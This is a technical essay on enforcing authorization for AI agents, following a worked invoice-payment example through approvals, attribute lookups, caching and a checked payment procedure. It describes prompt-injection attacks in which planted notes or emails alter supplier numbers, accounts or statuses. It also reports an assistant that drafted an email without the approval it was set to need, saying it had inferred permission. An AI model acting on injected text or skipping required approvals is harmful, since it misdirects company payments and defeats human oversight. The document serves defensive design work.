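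Standing approvals also need a limit on the combined effect of the actions they permit. Surapani and colleagues count such limits among the main unresolved problems of agent authorization, since many permitted actions can add up to something nobody intended to permit. AP2 partly addresses this for payments by letting a user approve a monthly payment with a total budget and a maximum number of occurrences, such as 12. To apply the budget, the verifier has to keep a record of all earlier payments under the mandate and add each new one to the total.

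### Ending authority with the task

Zhang and colleagues describe two 2026 proposals that withdraw authority automatically. PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, limits an approval to the task for which the user gave it. *Lingering Authority*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, gives a coding agent temporary capabilities and revokes them when the episode that justified them ends. But a legitimate action then needs a new approval whenever it comes up in a later task. For an agent that pays the same rent every month, this removes most of the benefit of a standing approval.

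Both approaches need a reliable sign that the task has ended. If the model makes that judgment, text it reads could lead it to treat the task as unfinished. The program can instead use an event the model doesn't control, such as the employee closing the payment run, with an expiry time in case that event never happens. Revocation stops later payments but doesn't reverse any already made.

Users often have no good way to withdraw an approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Most of the commercial agents did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. Michael and Roesner found no way inside the app to revoke its permission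 to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it.

The agent can change too. Zhang and colleagues mention research on whether an agent's authority should remain valid as the agent evolves. A company that replaces the model behind its accounts agent could end all standing approvals, because the manager gave them to a system that behaved differently.

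### What the manager sees

The verification steps ensure only that the agent executes what the manager approved. If the approval request contains a wrong account number and the manager accepts it, the record binds the payment to the wrong account. The manager therefore has to see the values that the payment service will receive, so the approval service should build the screen from the same canonical arguments that it stores or signs. An agent's summary cannot replace these values, for the same reasons that summaries are unsafe as a source of permissions.

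AP2 forbids language models in the trusted surface, and the company that provides the agent must keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. The confirmation screen also needs protection. In an example from the protocol's documentation, the agent sends one block of data that defines the screen and another that contains the mandates to sign. Both specify a payment of 150 dollars, written as "USD 150.00" in the first and 15000 cents in the second. If the trusted surface displayed the first block without checking it against the second, a compromised agent could show the user one payment and get a signature for another.

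Showing accurate values may not be enough, because few managers know a supplier's account number from memory. The screen for invoice 1183 could show the account in the supplier register next to the proposed one and mark any difference. If the agent explains why the payment is urgent, the screen should keep that explanation visibly separate from the values, since it may repeat something from Norwell's email.

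In some products, a setting that appears to require approval doesn't always make the agent ask for it. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for an email tool in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the call needed no approval, and when they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. Although a draft is harmless compared with a payment, the example shows why a company should count an approval only if its record came from a person's action on the approval screen. PPMF similarly accepts only confirmations that the platform has recorded.

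### How many prompts people can handle

Asking for approval of every action works only as long as people read the prompts. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on privacy fatigue, which found that overwhelmed users ignored warnings or granted more than they needed to. They see a high risk of this in commercial agents, which mostly offer a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that required permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode opened Gmail in its own remote browser without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same access. Michael and Roesner did not measure whether people became less careful as the prompts continued.

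*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a comparison by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing rules in advance about which consequences to permit. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which examines the same three arrangements, notes that when a rule tells the agent to ask, the user still has to decide about every action the rule covers.

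Yan's result favors approving individual actions over user-written rules, at least for one simulated day. It can't show whether a manager would still read each invoice after approving 50 correct ones a day for a year. Automatic review avoids the problem of fatigue, but it can misjudge what the user wanted. In the AmPermBench benchmark, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorized when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

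Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about whether they would let an agent access or share data in hypothetical situations, and used the findings to build a preliminary model that predicts such decisions. A prediction may be good enough to decide whether an agent can read a calendar. Relying on one for invoice 1183 would mean paying because the manager would probably have approved, but the company's rule requires the manager to actually look at the invoice.

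A company can reduce the number of prompts without broadening the approvals. The enforcement point can check the supplier's classification and the employee's limit first, and prompt the manager only about payments that pass. While Norwell was still under review, the manager would not have received a prompt about invoice 1183, because the payment would have failed whatever the answer was.

It can also present several payments together. EU law allows a single authentication for a batch, but according to the EBA, the code must then be specific to the total amount and the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, far more than anyone can check on a screen. A code that meets only the legal minimum would also remain valid if an agent swapped two amounts within the batch. If the batch pays Norwell 8,400 euros and a second supplier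 2,000 euros, swapping those amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. The company's own record should therefore list each payment separately, with its invoice number, account, amount and single-use number.

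## Looking up classifications and permissions at the moment of action

Unlike an approval, a supplier's classification or an employee's spending limit doesn't require a new decision for every payment. The company can keep classifications and limits in databases that the enforcement point queries for each payment. But the query gives no protection if it looks up the wrong supplier, returns an outdated answer or reads a record that an agent copied from Norwell's letter.

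### Separating the decision from the facts

Attribute-based access control allows or denies an action by comparing attributes of the requester, the thing acted on and the circumstances with a policy. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "status: approved". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two guides to this approach. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, divide the work among four components:

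| Component | Task | For the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | Runs or blocks the call | The program in front of the payment tool |
| Policy decision point | Computes "allow" or "deny" from the policy and the attributes | The code that evaluates *P*(*a*, *F*) |
| Policy information point | Retrieves the attributes | The code that queries the supplier register and the table of spending limits |
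| Policy administration point | Lets people write and test the policy | The finance staff's policy editor |

One program can do the first three jobs, as the enforcement point does for invoice 1183. The division still matters because the component that retrieves a fact usually has no authority to establish it. NIST's glossary entry *PIP* defines the policy information point as a "retrieval source", and *Minimal vs Fully Qualified Access Requests* (2023) notes that the attributes normally originate elsewhere. In the latter's example, a program asks whether Alice may approve transaction 123, sending only her username, the action and the transaction number. The policy information point then fetches Alice's job title, department and approval limit from the human resources system, and the transaction's owner and amount from the finance system.

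The requesting program could instead fill in all these values itself. That may be acceptable for ordinary code with access to the same databases, but it is dangerous when a language model writes the request. The shorter form has no field where the model could state Alice's limit.

### What makes a source authoritative

According to *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), an attribute provider can be the original authoritative source or an intermediary that repackages the source's information. An intermediary that did not verify an attribute itself needs a chain of evidence that someone with authority did, and that the attribute has stayed attached to the right person or thing since. An agent's memory of the supplier register is an intermediary without such a chain.

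The 2019 guide gives examples of three levels of confidence: low for self-reported values and public third-party sources, medium for authenticated sources, and high for original sources. Norwell's covering letter is self-reported, so it would rank lowest even if Norwell had signed it. The guide also separates authority from truth. A company may disagree with a credit score and still be sure which credit agency it came from. Similarly, if the purchasing staff approve a fraudulent supplier, a lookup in the supplier register will return "approved", and the enforcement point cannot detect the mistake.

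A single confidence scale has the same drawback as PPMF's ranking of sources, since even the best human resources system is not an authority on which suppliers the company has approved. The 2019 guide avoids this problem with an attribute practice statement, which lists the attributes in use and can name the authoritative source for each. In its example, the security office is the authority for clearances and human resources is the authority for names. Nobody may change their own clearance or change an object's attributes to gain access to it.

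### A lookup for invoice 1183

The enforcement point should query the supplier register itself, with read-only credentials that the agent cannot use. If it relied on the model to query the register through a tool and report the result, that result would pass through the model's input as text before reaching the check. The model might also skip the query, look up another supplier or use a contradictory line in an email instead. The model may still query the register to plan its work.

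For each fact, the company has to decide which record counts and which key identifies it:

| Fact | Record | Key | Origin of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwell's classification | Status in the supplier register | Supplier number | The accounts system's entry for invoice 1183 |
| The employee's limit | The finance staff's table of limits | Employee's account | The employee's login session |
| The manager's approval | The approval service's database | Fingerprint of the call | The proposed call |

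The components at both ends of the connection have to authenticate each other. The 2014 guide recommends strong authentication, along with attention to the origin, integrity and timeliness of each message. Timeliness matters because an attacker could record a genuine reply from last spring, when Norwell was approved, and resend it today. The usual protection, described in the 2019 guide, is for the signed reply to include information that the enforcement point supplied with its query, so an old reply doesn't match a new query.

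A database can return more than "yes" or "no", and the program needs a rule for every case:

| Reply about Norwell's status | Result for the condition | What the employee learns |
|---|---|---|
| One record, "approved" | Met | Nothing, unless another condition fails |
| One record, "under review" | Not met | The purchasing staff are still reviewing Norwell |
| No such supplier | Not met | Somebody has to register the supplier |
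| Two records for one number | Not met | The purchasing staff have to correct the register |
| An unfamiliar value, such as "approved (trial)" | Not met | The policy has no rule for this status |
| No reply within the time limit | Not met | The register is down, and the agent can try again later |

The last four rows are cases of failing closed. Each should have its own message, because an employee who sees only "payment refused" may look for a way around the check. The 2014 guide advises organizations to tell people how to obtain a missing attribute or request an exception.

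### When the lookup concerns the wrong supplier

Suppose Norwell is supplier 2071 and still under review, while an unrelated company, Norwell Logistics, is supplier 2017 and approved. A planted note gives Norwell's supplier number as 2017. The agent proposes a payment of 8,400 euros to supplier 2017, using Norwell's bank account as printed on invoice 1183. The enforcement point queries the right register over an authenticated connection and receives the correct status for supplier 2017, which is approved. The money goes to Norwell because the payment service uses the bank account in the call.

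The check and the payment referred to different companies. To prevent this, the program must derive both from one key. Let *k* be the supplier number that the accounts system holds for the invoice. The classification condition then becomes

status(*k*) = "approved" and account in the call = account(*k*),

where status(*k*) and account(*k*) both come from the supplier register. A payment tool can make this mistake impossible by accepting only an invoice number. The program then looks up the supplier, the amount and the account itself, and the model has nowhere to enter a different account.

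The invoice number may still come from injected text. If a planted note replaces 1183 with 1175, the program looks up the supplier, amount and approval for invoice 1175. The agent might then pay a legitimate invoice that the employee didn't mean, but it cannot use that invoice's approval to pay Norwell. This assumes that outsiders cannot change which supplier the accounts system links to an invoice. If a model fills in that link by reading the letterhead, a false letterhead could put the wrong supplier in the record.

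Names are unreliable keys for looking up records. A search by name or meaning returns the closest match, which may be the wrong record, such as Norwell Logistics. Different systems also use different names for the same thing. In an example from the 2019 guide, one organization calls a role "Job Lead" and another calls it "Task Lead". The agent can search by name or meaning to find candidates, but the enforcement point needs an exact identifier that matches one record.

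A lookup can also use the wrong identity. If the accounts agent logs in to the payment service with one account shared by all employees, the lookup may return the agent's limit but not the employee's. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents and the tools. Knowing which agent sent a request does not show that it may act for a particular person. A user may ask for something the organization prohibits, or may not be allowed to use a tool the organization offers. The enforcement point therefore has to look up both the employee's and the agent's permissions, and both must cover the payment.

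### When the answer is out of date

Querying a register for every decision takes time, so many systems keep a copy of recent answers, called a cache. The 2014 guide accepts caching for performance but warns that the cache will still contain any permission withdrawn since its last refresh.

These delays add up when one copy feeds another. If the supplier register updates a reporting database every hour, and the enforcement point refreshes its cache from that database every five minutes, an answer can be 65 minutes old. The purchasing staff could suspend Norwell at 10:00 and the agent could still pay it at 11:04, even though every component worked as designed.

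The register can also push changes to the enforcement point as they happen. This shortens the usual delay, but if a message about a suspension is lost, the old status stays in place, as it did when EAL-Bench's memory service rejected a withdrawal. Cached answers therefore need an expiry time even if the register pushes changes.

Google faced a subtler version of this problem with Zanzibar, the system that decides who may see or change items in services such as Drive, Photos and Calendar. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, call it the "new enemy" problem. It arises when someone withdraws a permission, other people rely on the withdrawal, and the system then applies the old permission to something new. The timeline shows one of their examples beside the equivalent for the accounts agent, with times added for illustration.

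| Time | Google's example | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | A server copies the document's access list, which includes Bob | The enforcement point copies Norwell's status, "approved" |
| 10:00 | Alice removes Bob from the list | The purchasing staff suspend Norwell |
| 10:01 | Alice asks Charlie to add new material, and he does | A clerk, relying on the suspension, enters a disputed Norwell invoice for the files |
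| 10:02 | Bob opens the document, and the server uses the 9:59 copy | The agent proposes to pay the invoice, and the enforcement point uses the 9:59 copy |
| Result | Bob reads material that Charlie added after Alice had removed Bob from the list | The company pays an invoice that the clerk entered only because Norwell was suspended |

Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp that respects the order of cause and effect. When a user saves new material, the application stores a token with it, called a zookie, that encodes the current time. Later checks on that material must use a version of the access list at least as recent as the zookie. In symbols,

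*T*<sub>removal</sub> < *T*<sub>material</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>check</sub>,

so every check on the new material takes Bob's removal into account. The application doesn't need the very latest list, and Zanzibar can answer most requests from a nearby copy.

This guarantee is too weak for a payment. Suppose the clerk enters a Norwell invoice on Monday, and the purchasing staff suspend Norwell on Tuesday. A copy of the register from Monday afternoon is newer than the invoice, so it would meet the zookie rule, and the agent could still pay Norwell on Tuesday evening. When a user wants to modify content, Zanzibar runs a stricter check that carries no zookie and uses the latest version of the list. A payment is more like a modification than a read, so the enforcement point should also use the latest record.

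Pang and colleagues explain why Google does not use the latest data for every permission check. Fresh answers often require a round trip to another region, and Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, handles more than 10 million requests per second. Checks that can use data more than ten seconds old outnumber those that need newer data by about a hundred to one. An accounts agent that pays only a few hundred invoices a day can query the register for every payment, as long as the query goes to the main database and not to a delayed copy.

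Even a live answer can become outdated between the check and the payment. Zanzibar's users face a similar problem when two people edit an access list at once. They read the list together with a "lock" record, and their changes go through only if nobody has modified the lock record in the meantime. If the company keeps the supplier register and the payment queue in one database, the program can add a payment to the queue on condition that Norwell's record hasn't changed since the check. The bank's systems are outside that database, so the record could still change in the short time between the order leaving the company and the bank making the payment.

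When the register is unavailable, the choice is between using an old answer and having none. The 2019 guide recommends keeping a recent set of attributes for emergencies when the authoritative source is unavailable. The 2014 guide gives the example of a ship with an unreliable connection at sea, which could download its crew's attributes before leaving because the crew will hardly change. Neither condition applies to Norwell, since an invoice can usually wait until the register is back and a supplier's status can change on any day. The company can still use cached refusals during an outage, because an outdated refusal delays a payment, whereas an outdated approval may lose 8,400 euros.

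### When the record itself came from untrusted text

Suppose the company has also given the agent write access to the supplier register so that it can correct addresses and add missing details. The agent reads Norwell's covering letter, sees that the register still lists Norwell as "under review", and changes the status to "approved". A day later, an employee asks it to pay invoice 1183. The enforcement point looks up Norwell in the correct register and finds the current status, "approved". The condition is met, even though that status came from Norwell's own claim.

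No improvement to the lookup can prevent this. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool can be both something the agent needs authorization to use and a source of untrusted content. The supplier register is both. Norwell's sentence entered the register through one tool call and was then used as a fact in authorizing another. The call that changed the status therefore needed as strict a check as the payment.

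#### Why copying a memory into a database doesn't make it authoritative

A database has some advantages over an agent's memory because it has fixed fields, it can restrict who writes to them, and a model doesn't rewrite its contents at every session. But none of these establishes who made the decision that a record describes. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the company can treat the register as controlling "Norwell is an approved supplier" only while the purchasing staff alone can enter that statement. Once the agent can write the status, an entry may be the agent's statement, and the agent may be repeating what Norwell told it.

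Under the least-authority rule, the new record has no more authority than the letter it came from. Copying the claim into the register can also do harm by removing the evidence of where it came from. A provenance label in memory might have marked the claim as external, but "approved" looks the same in the register whether a clerk or an agent entered it. Making the record impossible to alter doesn't help, because a mistaken entry then stays in place, as in EAL-Bench's event log.

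#### Reading, proposing and certifying

The company can keep most of the convenience by splitting write access in two:

| Right | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent and the enforcement point | Retrieves Norwell's current status |
| Propose | The agent and other employees | Adds a suggested change to a queue, with a link to the evidence |
| Certify | The purchasing staff | Changes the status that the policy uses |

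The agent may propose that Norwell become an approved supplier. The proposal goes into a separate table that no authorization policy reads, so it has no effect on payments until someone in purchasing acts on it.

This arrangement follows a model that David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy, and that accountants had long relied on two methods for this. One is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change important data only through procedures that keep it consistent. The other is separation of duties, which assigns different parts of an operation to different people. One of their examples closely resembles invoice 1183. A company authorizes a purchase, records the arrival of the goods and then of the invoice, and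 authorizes payment. If a different person does each of these four steps, a false payment requires some of them to conspire.

Their model uses four terms:

| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the supplier register |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the system protects | Norwell's status and bank account |
| Unconstrained data item | Data outside that protection, such as typed input | Norwell's letter, or the agent's note about it |
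| Transformation procedure | A certified program that takes protected data from one valid state to another | The "approve supplier" transaction |
| Integrity verification procedure | A program that tests whether protected data are valid | A nightly search for approved suppliers without a completed review |

Only a certified procedure may change protected data. The system authenticates each user and keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Every procedure writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what happened. People certify that the procedures are correct and that the list separates duties properly, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

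Clark and Wilson's rule for outside data matters most for agents. A procedure that accepts an unconstrained item must either turn it into valid protected data or reject it, whatever the item contains. Biba's strict policy has no such route from low integrity to high, which would make it impossible to enter a new supplier from a letter. But the procedure has to test the right thing. "Approved" is a permitted value of the status field, so a procedure that only checks the format would accept Norwell's claim. A procedure that asks a model whether the letter looks genuine would be subject to Fei and colleagues' text-only bound. The "approve supplier" transaction needs a decision by an entitled person and evidence that Norwell does not control:

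1. The agent proposes the change and attaches Norwell's letter.
2. A purchasing clerk compares the letter with independent sources, such as the official company register and a confirmation from Norwell's bank.
3. The clerk logs in and runs the transaction. The code verifies that the clerk may approve suppliers, did not propose this change and did not request a payment to Norwell.
4. In one database operation, the code writes the new status and a log entry with the clerk's name, the time and the evidence.

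#### Where the separation can fail

Having one agent propose a change and another certify it is a weaker safeguard than having two people do so. Both agents may read the same letter and make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties works because two employees would have to conspire to defeat it, but one planted sentence can mislead both agents.

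The division also fails if a clerk's agent works under the clerk's login, because the database would accept the agent's changes as the clerk's decisions. The certifying transaction must therefore require an action that the agent can't perform, such as a confirmation on a separate approval screen.

A company can require a person to certify changes to some fields in its records and still automate the rest. The agent can update delivery notes or a contact's preferred language on its own, because no policy depends on them. The supplier's bank account needs protection, and so does its telephone number if the purchasing staff call that number to confirm a new account. If the agent copied a false number from an attacker's email, the staff would call the attacker to confirm the attacker's account.

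The list of protected fields also changes when the policy does. Suppose the company later allows automatic payments to suppliers with the note "long-standing partner". Agents have been writing such notes for years, while the notes had no effect. The new rule turns them into authorization facts, much as the added license made Hardy's compiler unsafe. Anyone who adds an attribute to a policy should first find out who has been able to write it.

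Under the 2019 guide, organizations should log every change to stored attributes and control how people update them. A company that discovers its agent has been changing statuses can use this log to find the affected suppliers and return them to "under review". Without a log, it would have to review every approved supplier again.

### What agent standards supply and omit

Current standards for agents deal mainly with who may connect to what. The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the latest revision, released on July 28, 2026, tightens authorization, and that developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. MCP builds on OAuth, with the agent's program as the client and the tool server holding the protected resource. An authorization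 server issues access tokens, after interacting with the user if necessary.

Several rules make sure that a credential reaches only the party it is for:

- **The token names its destination.** According to the Model Context Protocol's security requirements, a client must state which server it wants a token for, and servers must validate the tokens they receive. A token for the mailbox server should therefore not work at the payment server, provided the authorization server supports this feature.
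- **The client's credentials belong to one issuer.** The Model Context Protocol's list of changes says that a client must not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server, and must register again if that server changes.
- **The client verifies who replied.** The Agentic AI Foundation reports that clients must now validate the issuer's identifier when an authorization response includes one.

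These rules help protect the connection to the supplier register, but they do not establish Norwell's status. A valid token can show that the accounts agent may call the payment tool on the employee's behalf, but not that the purchasing staff have approved Norwell or that a manager has approved invoice 1183. MCP also doesn't cover how the authorization server works internally, so the company must still decide which records that server consults and who may write to them.

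Some connections lack even this protection. *Authorization* (2025), part of the Model Context Protocol's previous revision, made authorization optional and covered only connections over HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. It advised against using the same procedure for servers that communicate through a program's standard input and output, as local tools often do.

A secure MCP connection protects the register's answer only until it reaches the client. If the model receives the answer and then fills in a status field for the check, the connection doesn't protect that last step. The enforcement point should act as the MCP client and look up the record itself.

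An access token can also act as a cache. If an authorization server writes the employee's limit of 10,000 euros into a token that is valid for an hour, and the finance staff lower it ten minutes later, the token will contain the old limit for another 50 minutes. The token should identify the employee, and the enforcement point should look up the limit.

OAuth can also record that one party acts for another. The *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* standard (RFC 8693, 2020) defines a field for the acting party, so a token can identify both the employee and the agent. A 2025 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would let a user consent to a specific agent. Both help the enforcement point choose the right keys for its lookups. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper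 that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published in February 2026, sets no requirements but invites comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to agents.

### Facts that have no register

Some policies depend on facts that nobody has recorded. A company may let its agent send a file to outsiders only if the file is public, but have no classification for most of its files. Employees know that the product brochure is public and the price list isn't, and they discuss doubtful cases with each other to decide them. The 2014 guide describes data owners who similarly decide access using unwritten criteria, such as whether they are familiar with a person's organization. An agent can find evidence of these judgments in emails, but that evidence is not a classification by the file's owner.

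**Creating a record** suits facts that come up often. The owner classifies each file once, and the enforcement point looks up the classification. On classified government networks, people usually cannot add a document without a proper marking. A company with thousands of old files can treat those without a classification as internal and let owners classify them as needed. A model can help if its judgment can only make access stricter. For example, it may mark a file as confidential on its own but need the owner's confirmation to mark it as public.

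The classification must also apply to a particular version of the file. If the owner classifies the brochure as public on Monday and a colleague adds unreleased prices on Tuesday, the classification is out of date. The record can include a hash of the file, so that any change returns the classification to "internal" until the owner reviews the file again.

Sometimes the company can define a vague term so that it can be checked against existing records. For example, a "long-standing supplier" could be one whose invoices the company has paid for at least 24 months. The payment system can compute this without relying on the agent's opinion of the relationship.

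**Asking a person** suits unusual cases. The program sends the question to the file's owner, along with the file and the name of the intended recipient, and treats a yes as approval of that one transmission. It should not store the answer as a general classification unless the owner says so. The program also has to look up the owner in a trusted record. If the agent chooses whom to ask, planted text could direct the question to someone who will say yes but has no authority over the file.

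**Refusing** is the remaining option when the file has no known owner or the owner doesn't reply. The employee can still send the file personally if company rules allow it, but is then responsible for judging whether it is public. Frequent refusals of the same kind suggest that the company needs a record, or that its policy depends on a distinction nobody has defined.

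## A complete decision procedure and how to test it

For invoice 1183, the company has a record of every fact the policy needs, so ordinary code can make the whole decision. The lookups, the approval check and the payment still have to fit together without gaps.

### From proposed call to payment

The procedure below runs in front of the payment service. Its only inputs are the proposed call and the employee's login session. If any step before the payment fails or cannot finish, the program refuses the call.

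```
pay(call, session):
  # 1. Put the call into its fixed format
  a = canonical(call)
  begin transaction

  # 2. Resolve identifiers
  employee = session.employee
  invoice  = accounts.exactly_one(a.invoice_number)

  # 3. Fetch each fact from its source
  supplier = register.get(invoice.supplier_number)
  limit    = limits.get(employee)
  earlier  = payments.find(invoice)
  approval = approvals.find(invoice)

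  # 4. Compare the call with the facts
  facts_ok = supplier.status == "approved"
         and a.supplier == invoice.supplier_number
         and a.account  == supplier.account
         and a.amount   == invoice.amount
         and a.amount   <= limit
         and earlier is empty

  # 5. Verify the approval
  approval_ok = approval is genuine, current and unused
            and approval names employee and session.agent
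            and approval.fingerprint == hash(a)

  # 6. Decide, and log the evidence either way
  if not (facts_ok and approval_ok):
      log refusal with evidence; commit transaction
      if facts_ok and approval is missing: ask the manager about a
      return refusal with reasons
  mark approval as used
  log a as a pending payment, with evidence and key k
  commit transaction

  # 7. Execute exactly what the program has checked
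  result = payment_service.send(a, key = k)
  log result
```

The decision procedure does not take the conversation, the retrieved documents or the agent's memory as inputs, so changing them cannot turn a refusal of this call into permission.

If the records are in the same database, the transaction keeps Norwell's status from changing before the program records the payment. Otherwise, the program should read the register just before it records the payment.

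Slow approvals need no special treatment. The program refuses the call while the manager decides, and the agent has to propose it again afterwards. The program then rereads every record. Without this second reading, a person can approve an action correctly, but the budget behind the approval may have run out by the time the action takes place, as Peng and Wu (2026) describe in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. Their system can also reserve part of a budget while the person decides, so that other payments don't use it up.

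The key *k* deals with lost confirmations. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single-use number does not always prevent a second payment. Suppose the money reaches Norwell but the bank's reply gets lost, and the agent asks the approval service for the record again. A service that tracks only used numbers might issue a new number for the same decision by the manager, so the service should allow only one record per decision. After a crash, the program resends the pending payment with the same key, and a payment service that recognizes the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the payment service ignores the key, the company can limit how many payments it authorizes but cannot guarantee that the money moves only once.

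### What memory may do for each fact

| Fact | Authoritative source | Permitted use of memory | If the source is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's classification | Status in the supplier register | Warn the employee that a payment will probably fail | Refuse and try again later |
| Supplier's bank account | Supplier register | Point out that an email gives a different account | Refuse |
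| Invoice's supplier and amount | Accounts system | Find the invoice number | Refuse |
| Employee's limit | Finance staff's table | Suggest asking a colleague with a higher limit | Refuse |
| Manager's approval | Approval service's record | Draft the request or remind the manager | Refuse, and accept no email as a substitute |
| Earlier payment | Payment database | Warn of a possible duplicate | Refuse, because silence doesn't show that the invoice is unpaid |
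| User's instruction | Authenticated original message | Remind the agent of the plan | Ask the user again |
| File's classification | Owner's record for that version | Suggest a classification to the owner | Treat the file as internal |

The number of memories that agree does not affect the third column. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, lets text from external sources describe things but not authorize actions, unless an entitled person endorses it. Its proof covers any number of copies, as long as an attacker cannot change the record of how each text arrived. So ten documents that call Norwell an approved supplier have no more authority than one.

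### Three decisions about Norwell

The traces below use the same employee and the same agent. In all of them, the agent's memory contains a note, taken from Norwell's email, that the manager has approved invoice 1183.

On Monday, the purchasing staff are still reviewing Norwell. They finish on Wednesday and change the register. On Thursday, the agent proposes the payment again, and the program asks the manager, who approves it at 10:00. Trace 3 is an alternative to trace 2. It starts from the same records, before any payment, but the agent has a different account number, which it took from an email.

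| Audit entry | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 9:15 | Thursday, 10:20 | Thursday, 10:20 |
| Proposed payment | Invoice 1183, Norwell, 8,400 euros, account ending in 4417 | The same | The same, but account ending in 9052 |
| Status in the register | "Under review", version 6 | "Approved", version 7, entered by a purchasing clerk | "Approved", version 7 |
| Account in the register | 4417, matches | 4417, matches | 4417, **differs** |
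| Employee's limit | 10,000 euros, sufficient | 10,000 euros, sufficient | 10,000 euros, sufficient |
| Earlier payment | None | None | None |
| Approval | None | Manager, Thursday 10:00, matches | Manager, Thursday 10:00, **account differs** |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Result | No request to the manager | Bank confirms the payment | Approval remains unused |

In trace 3, either account comparison would have stopped the payment, but each catches a problem the other misses. If an attacker got the register changed after the manager's decision, only the comparison with the approval would catch the new account. The comparison with the register is needed in case the manager approved a wrong account without noticing it on the screen.

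The entries list the record and version behind each fact, so an auditor can check them against the sources. Surapani and colleagues recommend also logging the user's instruction and the material that influenced the call. The program doesn't need this material to decide, but an investigator could use it to find the email with the false account number. These logs can contain personal data, so the company has to restrict who reads them and how long it keeps them.

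### Comparison with seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorizing agents. They applied these requirements to three configurations: a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol with OAuth inside a single organization; Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud service; and a hypothetical workflow between two companies. The hypothetical workflow met none of the requirements. The table adds the invoice procedure to the first two configurations.

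| Requirement | Protocol server with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Invoice procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Trace each call to verified people and agents | Partial | Substantial | Met within the company |
| R2: State explicitly what authority someone has delegated | Substantial | Partial | Met for one payment, but not for a request such as "settle this week's bills" |
| R3: Pass on no more authority than one has | None | None | Avoided: a subagent cannot use the approval at all |
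| R4: Limit what permitted actions add up to | None | None | Not met |
| R5: End authority with the time limit and the task | Substantial | Substantial | Partly met: the program checks expiry and withdrawal, but not whether the employee has canceled the task |
| R6: Check every call independently of the model | Substantial | Substantial | Met if the payment service accepts calls from no other program |
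| R7: Keep a tamper-resistant log that names people | Partial | Substantial | Met if the agent cannot alter the log |

The ratings in the middle columns are based on specifications and documentation, not on audits of working systems. Both configurations fall short on R3 and R4 because their components pass a credential to each other without a description of the task. The invoice procedure does better on R2 largely because its task is narrow.

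According to Surapani and colleagues, a check placed closer to the service is harder to bypass but has less information about the task. The invoice procedure needs only the call, the login and the records, so it can run directly in front of the payment service. A policy derived from the user's own words would also need an authenticated copy of those words there.

The survey ends with a checklist of eight questions to answer before deployment, with evidence such as a log excerpt or a test result. Surapani and colleagues expect most organizations to struggle with two of them. One is whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intentions. For invoice 1183 it doesn't, because the code compares every value in the call with a record. The other is whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires. The invoice procedure does nothing to prevent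 such a disclosure.

The remaining questions cover tracing, delegation, untrusted content, revocation, approval screens and appeals. The revocation question exposes a gap in the procedure. If the employee cancels the task at 10:15, the manager's approval is still valid at 10:20, so the agent could still pay. The program could close this gap by storing each task's state and refusing calls for canceled tasks.

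### When permitted actions add up

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates local violations, which are visible in a single call, from cumulative ones, which are visible only when the call is considered alongside earlier events. Suppose the employee, whose limit is 10,000 euros, has to pay 14,000 euros for one delivery and asks the supplier to split the bill into two invoices of 7,000. Each payment is within the limit, so the program would not notice the split, though the manager might.

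A running total, like the one behind AP2's monthly budgets, solves part of this problem. *AGATE* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, keeps such totals in a ledger, along with limits for single calls. An authorization with an amount limit doesn't cover a call if the program can't determine its amount. For the split invoice, the company could limit how much an employee may pay one supplier in a week.

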